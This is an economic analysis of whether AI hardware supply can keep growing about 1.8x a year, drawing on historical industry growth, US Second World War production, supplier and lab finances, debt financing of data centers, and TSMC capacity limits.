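The industries in the record differ from AI in how researchers chose them, in what researchers measured and, most importantly, in size. Wilson's data on mobile phone subscribers begin only in 1982, so the doubling that Epoch AI cites happened in the industry's first years. Solar power grew 1.5x a year until 2010, the year in which Jakhmola and colleagues find it first exceeded 0.15% of the world's electricity. Capital spending on AI chips and data centers is already close to 1% of world output.

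Adjusting for size strengthens the sceptics' comparison, because none of these industries grew nearly as fast once it was large. It also makes AI look more unusual. In the latest year of detailed data, AI's suppliers expanded physical output by 1.7x to 1.9x, much more than the historical pattern would predict at their size. A couple of years of data cannot show whether AI is different or has just not slowed down yet.

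These studies cover technologies that succeeded, so they probably overstate how fast a typical new industry grows. But Wilson's sample leans toward older and slower technologies, because an industry must have reached 60% of its ceiling to be included. That rule excludes industries still growing exponentially, such as solar power, mobile phones, and wind power everywhere except Denmark.

Wind and solar power have another weakness as a reference class, because governments set much of their pace. Odenweller and colleagues acknowledge that past growth rates for technologies that cannot yet compete on cost mainly reflect policy support, and not necessarily what is possible. If a country cut its solar subsidies, growth would peak even if suppliers could have built more. AI companies pay for their hardware with revenue and investors' money, so subsidy changes matter much less to them. Internet hosts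 and smartphones are better matches in this respect because they needed little coordination and spread through ordinary markets, but neither grew faster than 2x a year.

Besides politics, Jakhmola and colleagues list shortages of land, difficulties in connecting to the grid and local opposition as obstacles that slowed renewables. Data centers face all three, and chip factories face them to a lesser degree. The record of wind and solar power is therefore more relevant to the buildings and power supply that AI needs than to the chips.

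Wilson's comparisons also suggest that some technologies grow faster partly because they can use existing infrastructure. Energy-saving bulbs fitted into existing lamps and wind turbines fed existing grids, and both spread quickly for industries with so many units. Cars needed roads and fuel stations and took much longer. AI servers were at first more like the bulbs, since companies could put them in data centers that already had power. At the end of 2023, AI accounted for only about 8% of data center capacity in North America, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited by Epoch AI. Total capacity had grown by about 20% a year since 2019. AI could therefore expand much faster than the data center industry as a whole, but as it outgrows the available space and power, it depends more on new infrastructure, as cars did.

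The choice of unit matters less for the older industries than for AI. Power plant capacity in megawatts includes some technical progress, because later plants used larger turbines. But the average new coal unit in rich countries grew by only 1.08x a year between 1955 and 1973, from 100 to 400 megawatts. Better chips contribute several times as much to annual growth in AI compute.

### How large a slowdown the record supports

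In these studies, no industry's physical growth exceeded 2x a year for several years in peacetime, and the industries that came close were mostly small or easy to fit into what already existed. This is a reason to expect AI's physical growth to fall below its recent pace, but compute could still grow quickly because better chips add to the growth from manufacturing and construction.

The next table combines several historical rates of physical growth with a steady improvement in chips of 1.4x a year.

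| Physical growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Growth in compute sales per year | Increase in annual compute sales over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | Needed to stay on the current trend | 2.5x | 39-fold |
| 1.5x | Solar power, 2001 to 2010 | 2.1x | 19-fold |
| 1.4x | Wind and solar power, average for 1995 to 2010 | 2.0x | 15-fold |
| 1.14x | Solar power's share of electricity, projected for 2023 to 2030 | 1.6x | 6.5-fold |

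If AI's physical output grew only as fast as wind and solar power did in their best years, compute sales would still double every year. After four years, they would be less than half of what the current trend implies. That would be a large shortfall for anyone planning training runs, but still far faster growth than is normal in other industries. The bottom row is the right comparison if size alone determines how fast an industry can grow. The middle rows are more plausible if solar power slowed for reasons that AI's wealthy buyers can overcome, such as limited subsidies or too few grid connections.

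## How fast production has grown in wars and other emergencies

In wartime, governments want more weapons than factories can make and will pay almost any price for them. War production therefore tests whether near-unlimited demand can overcome the limits on peacetime growth. Denain and Rivière collected six cases in which a sudden shock raised demand for a complex physical product and compared yearly growth factors before and after the shock.

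| Product | Growth before | Growth after | Increase in growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0x | 4.65x | about 4.7 times |
| Drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 times |
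| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0x | 1.7x | about 1.7 times |

Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks raised growth factors by 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases. That range fits the planes, tanks and shells but leaves out synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, and drones, whose growth hardly changed. They say the drone growth figure, 1.32x, is for first-person-view drones, the small ones that pilots steer by video. But they also report that Ukraine's war took production of these from artisan workshops to more than 2 million a year, which would need much faster growth. The row probably covers drones of all kinds, most of them unrelated to the war.

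Peacetime industries have rarely grown faster than 2x a year. Production in the American cases grew well above that rate, so extreme demand can push growth beyond the usual peacetime range, at least for finished weapons.

### How long the surge lasted

An average growth factor can hide a rapid slowdown, so the next table shows growth year by year. It is calculated from output figures in *War Production in 1944* (1945), the annual report of the War Production Board, which directed American war industry.

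| US output | 1941 to 1942 | 1942 to 1943 | 1943 to 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All munitions | 3.7x | 1.8x | 1.1x |
| Aircraft (by value) | 3.5x | 2.1x | 1.3x |
| Synthetic rubber | 2.7x | 10.3x | 3.3x |
| Aluminum | 1.8x | 1.7x | 0.9x |
| Refined copper | 1.1x | 1.0x | 0.9x |
| Steel | 1.04x | 1.03x | 1.01x |

Munitions output nearly quadrupled in 1942 and roughly doubled in 1943. Production did not come close to military requirements until the last quarter of 1943, so weak demand cannot explain that year's slower growth. Weak demand was part of the reason output leveled off in 1944, when the armed forces cut some programs and the Board expected surpluses of some materials.

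Aircraft production is the best precedent for a long surge. Aircraft output grew 28-fold from 1939 to 1944, according to a Federal Reserve index reproduced in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, by Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt. That is an average of 1.9x a year, slightly more than the 1.8x that AI's suppliers need to stay on trend. In 1940 President Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 planes. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets thought this was beyond the country's capacity, but the industry built 96,359 in 1944 alone.

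### How factories multiplied their output

The quickest way to expand was to take over existing factories. In January 1942 the head of the War Production Board ordered carmakers to stop building passenger cars the following month, regardless of existing contracts, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *War Industries* (1942). Their sales fell from an average of 3.3 million cars a year from 1935 to 1941 to 139 cars in 1943. They went on to make three-quarters of the country's aircraft engines and almost half of its machine guns, according to San Jose State University.

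*Conversion for War* (Geschelin, 1942) describes car plants switching to war equipment with virtually no new machine tools, even though the work was more demanding. A connecting rod for the Allison aircraft engine took 93 operations, compared with 25 for a Cadillac's. Denain and Rivière estimate that retooling an American car plant today takes 6 to 10 months, while building an equivalent factory takes at least two years in most Western countries. AI computing capacity can grow this way only where suitable factories exist, because chipmakers can switch production lines from phone and PC chips to AI chips but cannot turn a car plant into a leading-edge fab.

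Aircraft makers also had to change how they worked, because before the war they built planes almost by hand to each customer's specifications. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) uses monthly reports from 61 plants to study how they expanded. The military agreed to buy standard models and modify them afterwards, which let plants set up production lines with interchangeable parts. Plants also passed work to smaller feeder plants, whose share of the hours spent on each plane rose from 10% to 30% at the median plant.

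After January 1942, hours worked and factory floor space both grew about 2.5x, while the number of planes produced grew about 3.5x. Measured in doublings, extra labor and space account for almost three-quarters of that growth and higher productivity for the rest. Productivity rose much more if output is measured by weight, because the planes were getting larger.

Ilzetzki also tested whether demand itself made plants more productive. The government gave more orders to plants that were already efficient, so Ilzetzki used changes in demand for whole classes of aircraft, such as bombers or fighters, which depended on military strategy rather than any one plant's performance. An extra 1% of demand raised a plant's output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. The gains were 60% to 100% larger in plants that had started the war closest to capacity.

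This is good evidence that suppliers under pressure find ways to produce more, but chip fabs probably have less room to do so. Aircraft plants were adopting mass production for the first time, and even at its peak in late 1942, the median plant used only 52% of the capacity it would have had with full shifts around the clock. Fabs are already highly automated and run day and night, so increasing their output depends more on new buildings and tools. Even during the war, aircraft makers typically waited about nine months for money spent on buildings to become usable floor space.

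The government also redirected inputs to war production. The War Production Board could compel any producer to accept war orders and could requisition property, according to *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the wartime agencies. Its Controlled Materials Plan allotted steel, copper and aluminum to each government buyer every quarter, and the buyers passed their allotments down to contractors and subcontractors. The government banned some civilian uses, such as chrome in cars. It also took on much of the financial risk by funding nearly two-thirds of spending on new facilities in 1942 and by paying most aircraft makers their costs plus a fixed fee.

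It is unclear how much of the surge came from central planning. The Controlled Materials Plan took effect only in the second quarter of 1943, after munitions growth had peaked, and the earlier priority system worked badly. Officials even had factories built that could never have obtained enough raw materials. Bans on civilian production came earlier and probably mattered more, because they freed whole factories and their workers.

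Removing one shortage usually exposed another. According to the War Production Board, new machine tools let factories use more metal than the country could produce, and once metal was available, components such as bearings, valves and small motors ran short. In the first 20 months after the United States entered the war, more items missed their production schedules than met them.

### Finished weapons and basic materials

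Output of basic materials grew far more slowly than output of weapons. Moore (1944) found in *The Rise in Total Output of Industrial Materials* that American output of these materials rose 35% from 1939 to 1942, or roughly 10% a year. That was more than five times the average rate between the wars, but hardly faster than in the First World War and slower than the 12% a year of the recovery from 1932 to 1937. Metal output grew fastest, at 18% to 20% a year, according to Moore's *Changes in Output of Individual Industries*.

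Much of the increase came from idle capacity, which was plentiful because unemployment was still around 17% at the end of the 1930s. Moore's *The Decline in the Rate of Growth of Industrial Materials Output* dates the end of rapid growth to June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war. Output then stayed roughly flat for two years. Steelmakers had added only 8% to their capacity in three years because most new plants were for munitions.

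Moore's *Industrial Materials Output and Total Industrial Production in Peace and War* reports that total industrial production kept rising and by 1942 was 68% above its 1939 level. The size of the gap between growth in total production and growth in materials output is uncertain, because the Federal Reserve estimated much of the output of finished goods from hours worked. Losman and colleagues give a much wider gap, with manufactured goods up 300% and raw materials up 60% between 1940 and 1944. But a fourfold rise in all manufacturing is hard to reconcile with the Federal Reserve's index, which in July 1943 was only 90% above its 1939 level.

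Weapons could multiply even though the economy grew slowly, because they took a larger share of it. At constant prices, American war output grew 5.4x from 1941 to 1944 while the whole economy grew 1.22x. War's share of the economy rose from 9% to 40%, or 4.4x, so

growth in war output = growth in its share × growth in the economy = 4.4 × 1.22 ≈ 5.4.

Nearly all of the surge in war output came from its rising share of the economy. That share has a ceiling, as does AI's share of the world's wafers. War output leveled off well before it took up the whole economy, growing only 2% in 1944, once its share had stopped rising.

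Output of a few materials did grow quickly. Aluminum output grew 1.7x a year for two years, and synthetic rubber output grew 90-fold in three years. Both industries were small. In 1941 the country produced about 200 times as much steel as aluminum by weight. Leading-edge chipmaking uses little material compared with steelmaking, so aluminum and rubber may be better precedents for it. But even with heavy government funding, the rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing and produced very little until 1943.

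Higher prices alone did little to raise copper production. The government paid mines a premium of 17 cents a pound for output above a quota, which brought the price of the extra copper to 29 cents a pound. Yet refined copper output rose only 8% in 1942, did not grow in 1943 and fell in 1944. It might have fallen sooner without the premium, since mines were losing workers to the armed forces.

### Applying the wartime range to chips

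Suppose an input to AI hardware has been growing 20% a year, or 1.2x, which is about how fast North American data center capacity grew from 2019 to 2023. If a demand shock raised its growth factor by as much as in Denain and Rivière's cases, it would grow between

1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68x and 1.2 × 2.2 = 2.64x a year.

After four years, output would be 8 to 49 times its starting level, when it would otherwise have doubled. AI needs growth of 1.8x a year, or about 10x over four years. That is near the bottom of the range, so on these numbers wartime growth would be enough to keep AI on trend.

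But the range comes from finished weapons, whose makers could take materials, workers and factories from other industries. For Moore's basic materials, the growth factor rose only 1.08-fold, from about 1.02x between the wars to 1.10x after 1939. Applying that 1.08-fold rise to the same input gives growth of 1.3x a year, or less than a threefold increase in four years.

In this example, predicted growth therefore depends heavily on which wartime product chips resemble. AI chip production can grow as weapons production did while it is taking fab capacity from other chips. Once it needs new fabs, the better comparisons are steel, aluminum and rubber. The example does not show that any particular input can grow 1.7x a year, because the method ignores how long factories take to build and would predict growth of at least 1.4x even for an industry that had not been growing.

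AI's recent growth already includes the response to a shock, the surge in demand that followed ChatGPT, so forecasters should not multiply it by 1.4 to 2.2.

### Whether AI could outdo a war economy

Demand for AI could last longer than demand for weapons. American business leaders feared a postwar glut, so they were reluctant to add capacity even after the country entered the war. The boom did end, and national output fell 19% in 1946. AI's suppliers have more reason to build if they expect demand to keep growing, and so far it has. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in May 2026 that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

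AI also has more room to grow within the economy than American war production had by 1943. US investment in AI data centers and hardware is about 1.4% of GDP, while US aircraft purchases alone peaked at 10% of prewar GDP. But if AI investment grew 1.8x a year, it would pass the wartime aircraft peak within four years.

No government controls AI's supply chain the way the War Production Board controlled American industry. AI companies can outbid phone makers for chips but cannot order them to stop making phones. The US government could not simply order the expansion either, because the most important suppliers are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. AI companies and their suppliers must also bear most of the risk that the US government took on in the 1940s.

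Artillery shells may be the closest match in this respect, because Western governments paid for more of them without taking over their economies. Shell output grew 1.7x a year, slightly below the rate AI needs, even though shells are far easier to make than chips.

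## Whether high returns speed up supply

AI companies have to pay their suppliers to expand, as Western governments did with makers of artillery shells. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Patel and Dean argue that AI companies can easily afford this because AI hardware earns far more than suppliers spend to add capacity. Their arithmetic mostly holds up. It is less certain that a lack of money is holding suppliers back, or that AI will earn enough to keep the spending growing.

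### Nvidia's earnings and TSMC's factories

TSMC had invested about $150 billion over the five years before Patel and Dean wrote. If those investments lose their value over five years, they cost $30 billion a year. Nvidia uses roughly 20% of TSMC's capacity, so its share is about $6 billion a year, from which it made about $200 billion of revenue. This comparison exaggerates the return because Nvidia also pays for memory, packaging, and TSMC's running costs and profit. But at a gross margin of about 75%, Nvidia's production costs would be around $50 billion, which still leaves a great deal to spend on suppliers.

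The gap has since widened. Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the three months to October 2026, while TSMC's capital budget for all of 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion (van Gerven, 2026, *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B*).

But TSMC has plenty of its own money. Its managers reported in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that operations brought in 2.3 trillion Taiwan dollars in 2025, while capital spending took 1.3 trillion ($40.9 billion). The company ended the year with $98 billion in cash and securities. In the second quarter of 2026, operations brought in 783 billion Taiwan dollars and capital spending took 496 billion, according to TSMC (2026). TSMC could have built considerably more without help, so it does not need a subsidy from Nvidia. Its customers can help more by protecting it against the risk of building too much.

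### Paying double for gas turbines

The three large makers of gas turbines expect to earn about $100 billion over five years from selling roughly 100 gigawatts of turbines. Together they invest about $5 billion a year across all their businesses. Patel and Dean calculate that if data center companies paid $200 billion for the same turbines, the extra $100 billion would fund 20 years of investment at that rate.

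A premium that doubled the price of turbines would add only about 3% to the cost of a data center. At $100 billion for 100 gigawatts, turbines cost $1 billion per gigawatt, while Patel and Dean's figures imply that a complete data center costs about $30 billion per gigawatt. Even doubling the price of all power generation would add about 7%.

A delay costs far more. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (not the Patel of Patel and Dean) estimates that renting a gigawatt of AI capacity costs roughly $10 billion a year. At that rate, a data center that has its chips but no electricity loses more than $800 million in rent each month. Paying double for turbines is worthwhile if they arrive five or six weeks sooner.

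This shows that buyers would pay, but higher prices do not necessarily produce more turbines. If the makers already sell everything they can build, higher offers only change which buyers get the turbines and raise the makers' profits. The wartime premium for American copper, for example, barely raised output. The money is more likely to speed up supply if buyers tie it to new production through arrangements such as deposits or guaranteed orders. Dylan Patel says that Google is already spending a large part of its 2026 capital budget on deposits for turbines due in 2028 and 2029.

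### Why suppliers hesitate

A factory for turbines or transformers lasts for decades. Patel and Dean estimate that, at normal profit margins, building one is worthwhile only if AI demand continues for 10 to 30 years. The companies that would build these factories have also seen booms end. In the early 2000s, turbine makers expanded massively because demand for electricity seemed about to soar. Demand collapsed instead, and the excess capacity nearly bankrupted some of them.

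Patel and Dean propose that buyers pay margins high enough for the supplier to recover its investment within a couple of years. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and normally earns $100 million a year. If demand disappears after three years, the owner has lost $700 million. If buyers pay enough for the factory to earn $500 million a year, the owner has gained $500 million by then. The buyers will have paid an extra $1.2 billion, so they bear the loss instead of the owner.

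TSMC's fabs pay for themselves much faster, but its managers have the same worry. When an analyst asked about a possible AI bubble in January 2026, chief executive C.C. Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether demand was real. TSMC was about to invest more than $50 billion in a year, and he said that doing so carelessly would be "a big disaster". Wei had spent three or four months questioning the cloud companies that buy his customers' chips, and after checking their finances he concluded that they were richer than TSMC.

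TSMC then budgeted $52 billion to $56 billion for 2026 and raised the figure by about 15% in July, citing long-term commitments from customers. Morningstar describes the increase as a response to hyperscalers raising their 2027 budgets. But Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company kept its July budget in October, even though it expected sales to grow much faster than the 30% it had forecast in January.

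The next table compares TSMC's capital spending with that of five large buyers (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle), using totals from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026).

| Capital spending ($ billions) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five large buyers | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1.8x |
| TSMC | 30 | 41 | 62 | 1.4x |

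TSMC has responded to demand by doubling its investment in two years, but the buyers more than tripled theirs. TSMC's capacity will probably grow more slowly than its spending, because the same amount of capacity costs substantially more with each new generation of chips. Output of AI chips could still grow faster, since they accounted for less than a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2025 and can take a larger share of its factories. Even so, high returns seem so far to have raised investment in new fabs by less than the 1.8x a year needed for AI's physical output.

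Buyers are taking on more of the risk. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's results. That would cover more than three years of production at Nvidia's latest spending rate of about $29 billion a quarter, or just over a year and a half if its production costs double each year. These commitments are the best evidence that buyers can persuade suppliers to expand, because Nvidia may owe money even if its customers stop ordering. But they still cover much less than the 10 to 30 years of demand that makers of power equipment need.

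Nvidia also has other uses for its profits. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter, over 40% of what it earned.

### Who earns the returns

The profits from AI are concentrated among chip companies, but people who argue from high returns treat AI as one very profitable business. The latest results cover roughly the third quarter of 2026. TSMC's are from Nordqvist (2026), *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, Anthropic's are from Fortune's report on its November securities filing, and OpenAI's are from a November report in The Next Web.

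| Company | Revenue ($ billions) | Profit or loss ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 115.8 | 65.3 (net) |
| TSMC | 46.7 | about 24 (net) |
| Anthropic | 17 | −0.6 (operating) |
| OpenAI | about 10 | −10.9 (adjusted operating) |

Nvidia's profit was more than twice the combined revenue of the two leading labs. Most of that profit comes from the capital budgets of hyperscalers and other cloud companies, which expect to recover the money from labs, businesses that rent computing power, and their own products. Nvidia's earnings are therefore good evidence that buyers want chips now, but weaker evidence that AI services will earn enough to pay for them, because Nvidia is paid before its customers recover their spending.

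Anthropic's results are more encouraging than the loss suggests. Its revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier, and it had made an operating profit in the previous quarter. The company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power, so a shortage of compute was partly responsible. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, but 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year.

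Labs also have to guess how much capacity to buy. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that they often commit to it before they know how many customers they will have. Buying too much destroys their margins, and buying too little drives customers to competitors. Dylan Patel says that Anthropic deliberately bought less than it thought it could use, to avoid the risk of bankruptcy, and then had to look for capacity at short notice. OpenAI signed much larger deals earlier.

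### What rental prices reveal

The price of renting an older chip is a useful measure of how scarce chips are. Dylan Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and operate over five years. It rented for around $2 an hour in 2024. If companies could buy as many newer chips as they wanted, the rental price should have fallen to about $1 in 2026, because Blackwell chips do much more work per dollar. Instead, some AI labs signed two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour.

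At $2.40 an hour, a chip's owner keeps about 42% of the rent after costs, compared with 30% at $2. One reason for the higher rent is that the same chip can now run a more capable AI model at a lower cost, so its output is worth more.

These prices support Patel and Dean's view that demand is strong. They also show that several years of very high returns had not yet produced enough new chips to lower the price of old ones. However, $2.40 is the top of the range that one analyst has seen, and most capacity is on longer contracts at older prices. The cloud company CoreWeave has rented out more than 98% of its computing power for over three years. Rising prices therefore increase the profits of companies with spare capacity, but do little for those that have already sold theirs.

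### Where the money comes from

Hyperscalers could at first pay for data centers with profits from their other businesses. The five companies' capital spending rose from about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023 to $381 billion in 2025. Plans for 2026 grew during the year. According to The Next Web (2026), analysts' average forecast for AI capital spending rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. By October, Fortune put the plans of just four companies at up to $740 billion: about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta.

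Some of this money pays for deposits and for buildings that will open in 2027 or later, so spending on new projects comes before the capacity it pays for.

In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the five companies' cash capital spending was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing about 23%. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Cash flow would cover 72% of spending one year after that point and about half after two years.

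By late October 2026, free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was already negative at both Alphabet and Meta, according to a Bloomberg analysis reported by The Next Web. Epoch AI's extrapolation of earlier trends had it turning negative around the start of 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta. Bloomberg also counted more than $3 trillion of future spending that the five companies had committed to. That total is not comparable with a year's capital spending because it includes energy contracts, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. But the commitments give suppliers more assurance of future demand than annual budgets alone would.

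The companies are still profitable because they spread the cost of equipment over several years in their accounts, but they increasingly need outside money. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds.

### Whether lenders will fill the gap

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic, provides the most detailed evidence on borrowing. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure, although its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of loans for the project, many of which investors arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026.

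About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money in stages as the equipment arrives, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, must cover most of the investors' losses.

Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of this debt. Investors lent $6 billion of that at one percentage point above the yield on US government debt and the other $24 billion at 5.75%. They lent the remaining $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5%. The lenders without a guarantee are also repaid last, and part of the 2.75-point gap may compensate them for that, so Broadcom's guarantee lowers the interest rate by at most 2.75 points. A further $15.2 billion pays for five data centers, and Google promises partial support if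 the cloud company renting them cannot pay.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power for frontier labs. That is reasonable for 2026, because lenders provided several times Anthropic's annual revenue, and the company's revenue has since risen to an annual rate of more than $47 billion.

The case is weaker evidence of what would happen at ten times the scale. Only 13% of the money for TPUs came from investors who accepted Anthropic's credit without Broadcom's. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to support more than 20 gigawatts in similar deals by 2028. At the same amount per gigawatt, that would require roughly $700 billion of debt, of which suppliers would have to guarantee about $600 billion. Their guarantees would also be weakest when lenders most needed them, because a collapse in AI demand would hurt Broadcom's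 business just as its customers stopped paying.

Credit has already limited some buyers. Dylan Patel recalls about four months when suppliers of computing power refused to sign deals with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay. They changed their minds after it raised $110 billion. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck in the AI buildout, citing costs of up to $50 billion per gigawatt and a possible total of almost $7 trillion by 2030. The claim introduces a discussion with executives of three smaller cloud companies, Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which depend on outside money far more than hyperscalers do. That may explain much of the disagreement with Epoch AI.

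Larger companies are more likely to be limited by expected returns than by a shortage of money. S&P Global (2026) observes that investment cycles turn when the return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. If lenders without a guarantee require 8.5%, the next data center has to return more than that after covering the cost of replacing it.

### What 1.8x a year would cost

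If worldwide capital spending on AI started at $1 trillion a year and grew by the 1.8x a year that physical output needs, it would reach

$1 trillion × 1.8^4 ≈ $10.5 trillion

by the fourth year. The table compares this with world output, taken as about $120 trillion today.

| Year | AI capital spending ($ trillions) | Share of today's world output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.5% |
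| 2 | 3.2 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 5.8 | 4.9% |
| 4 | 10.5 | 8.7% |

If world output grew 5% a year in money terms, the final share would be about 7%. That amount would still be almost twice the $5.5 trillion that Wachter and Wachter project for all US private fixed investment in 2026, including housing, factories and offices.

Revenue would have to grow enormously to justify this spending. Suppose chips make up 65% of it and last five years, while everything else lasts 15. Replacing the equipment bought over the whole period would cost about $3.4 trillion a year, before electricity, staff or any profit. If chips last only three years, as Patel and Dean assume, the figure would be nearly $5 trillion. The rise in H100 rents supports the five-year assumption, at least while chips are scarce.

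Anthropic and OpenAI together now earn about $108 billion a year. Reaching $3.4 trillion in four years would take growth of about 2.4x a year, which is slower than their recent growth. They would not need to earn all of it, because hyperscalers also use AI to sell advertising and other services. But $3.4 trillion is hard to reach with products like today's. Patel and Dean calculate that if all 27 million of the world's software engineers paid $1,000 a month for AI agents, the revenue would be $324 billion a year, less than a tenth of what this example needs. The rest would have to come from AI doing a substantial share of other office work, where wages total tens of trillions of dollars.

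Lower chip prices could make data centers cheaper. If Nvidia's gross margin fell from 75% to 50%, its prices would halve. Assuming for simplicity that all the money for chips goes to Nvidia, a data center would cost about a third less, and the same budget would buy about 1.5 times as much physical capacity. This gain would come only once and would equal about eight months of growth at 1.8x a year.

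Financial analysts expect spending to grow much more slowly than 1.8x a year. *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart from the investment company Vanguard, shows spending rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. At 1.8x a year, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030. If spending stayed flat and chips improved 1.4x a year, compute sales would also grow about 1.4x a year. Analysts are probably too cautious about the later years, since they raised their 2026 forecast by half in six months. But spending could reach several times their forecast and still be far below the 1.8x trend.

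### Earlier investment booms

Historical comparisons of AI spending often mix the level of investment as a share of GDP with the rise in that share since the boom began. Vanguard charts the rise, in percentage points, so its figures look much lower than estimates of the level.

| Boom in the United States | Highest level (share of GDP) | Rise since the boom began (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
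| Railways | nearly 5%, early 1870s | about 1.3, from the 1850s |
| Cars after the Second World War | | about 1.3 |
| Telecoms | about 1.5%, late 1990s | about 1.2 |
| AI | 2.4%, 2026 forecast | about 1.1 so far |

The two railway figures cover different decades and use different measures. The higher one comes from Fortune (2026), while Vanguard's *Cumulative returns of the broad U.S. stock market* dates its railway cycle from the 1850s. On Vanguard's measure, AI has almost matched the railway, car and telecoms booms in under four years, whereas those took five or six years to peak.

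Estimates of AI investment as a share of American GDP depend on what they include. Wachter and Wachter get 2.4% by dividing the five companies' worldwide capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, by American GDP. Epoch AI's narrower figure for American investment is 1.4%. By the broader measure, AI has passed the telecom boom. Growth of 1.8x a year would raise its share to almost 8% by 2028, well above the railway peak, but Wachter and Wachter estimate 3.4% for 2027, which implies growth of about 1.4x.

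Their paper also contains the best argument that high spending is rational. They assume that companies invest only if they expect at least to break even, and calculate that AI would have to become about 2.7 times more productive to justify the planned spending. They warn that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion to their investment. But the method measures what managers appear to believe, and railway and telecom investors also believed they would earn a return.

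American railways went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. Until recently, many investors thought AI would avoid this pattern because established companies were funding it from their profits, but that protection weakens as hyperscalers and labs raise money from lenders and shareholders. A bust would quickly slow compute growth, since chips make up most of the spending and companies would stop ordering them. Some of the investment would outlast the bust. Crusoe, for example, started out building data centers to mine bitcoin with natural gas that would otherwise have been wasted, and is now helping to build OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas.

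## Chip factories and the few suppliers behind them

AI companies can buy only as many chips as a handful of firms can make, however much money they have. Buyers have few suppliers to persuade to expand, but any supplier that cannot expand limits every buyer. The most detailed public estimate of that limit comes from Dylan Patel, in a March 2026 interview. His firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on the chip supply chain, so outsiders cannot check many of his figures. The firm also benefits when people worry about shortages, because it sells forecasts of them. But ASML's own plans for 2026 and 2027, published four months later, are close to his estimates.

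### Capacity taken from phones and PCs

AI chips have been taking over production lines that used to serve phones and PCs. According to Dylan Patel, Apple used the vast majority of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity in 2025. Apple is now moving to the newer 2-nanometer process, and Nvidia's Rubin chips are taking its place. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to have around 70% of 3-nanometer capacity by 2027.

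A company using 70% of a production line's capacity can grow only another 1.4x on it, and only by displacing every other customer, including Google and Amazon, whose newest AI chips use the same process. Patel says AI chips can take almost no more capacity from phones and PCs, now that Nvidia is the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. That is probably too strong for TSMC as a whole, since AI chips brought in less than a fifth of its revenue in 2025. He also expects AI chips to move to the 2-nanometer lines later, but TSMC is still building up that capacity.

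Ordering early matters as much as having the money to order. TSMC prefers to give capacity to makers of ordinary processors, because demand for those is steadier, but Nvidia placed large, non-cancellable orders well before Google and Amazon did. According to Patel, when Google asked for more capacity in late 2025, TSMC replied that it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026. Nvidia's early orders clearly helped Nvidia, but they helped AI as a whole only to the extent that TSMC added capacity or made fewer chips for other uses.

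### Packaging and memory

In 2024, Epoch AI thought that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory were limiting the supply of AI chips. It estimated from manufacturers' expansion plans that a single training run in 2030 could use between 20 million and 400 million H100-equivalents, a twentyfold range that reflects how uncertain chip supply was six years ahead.

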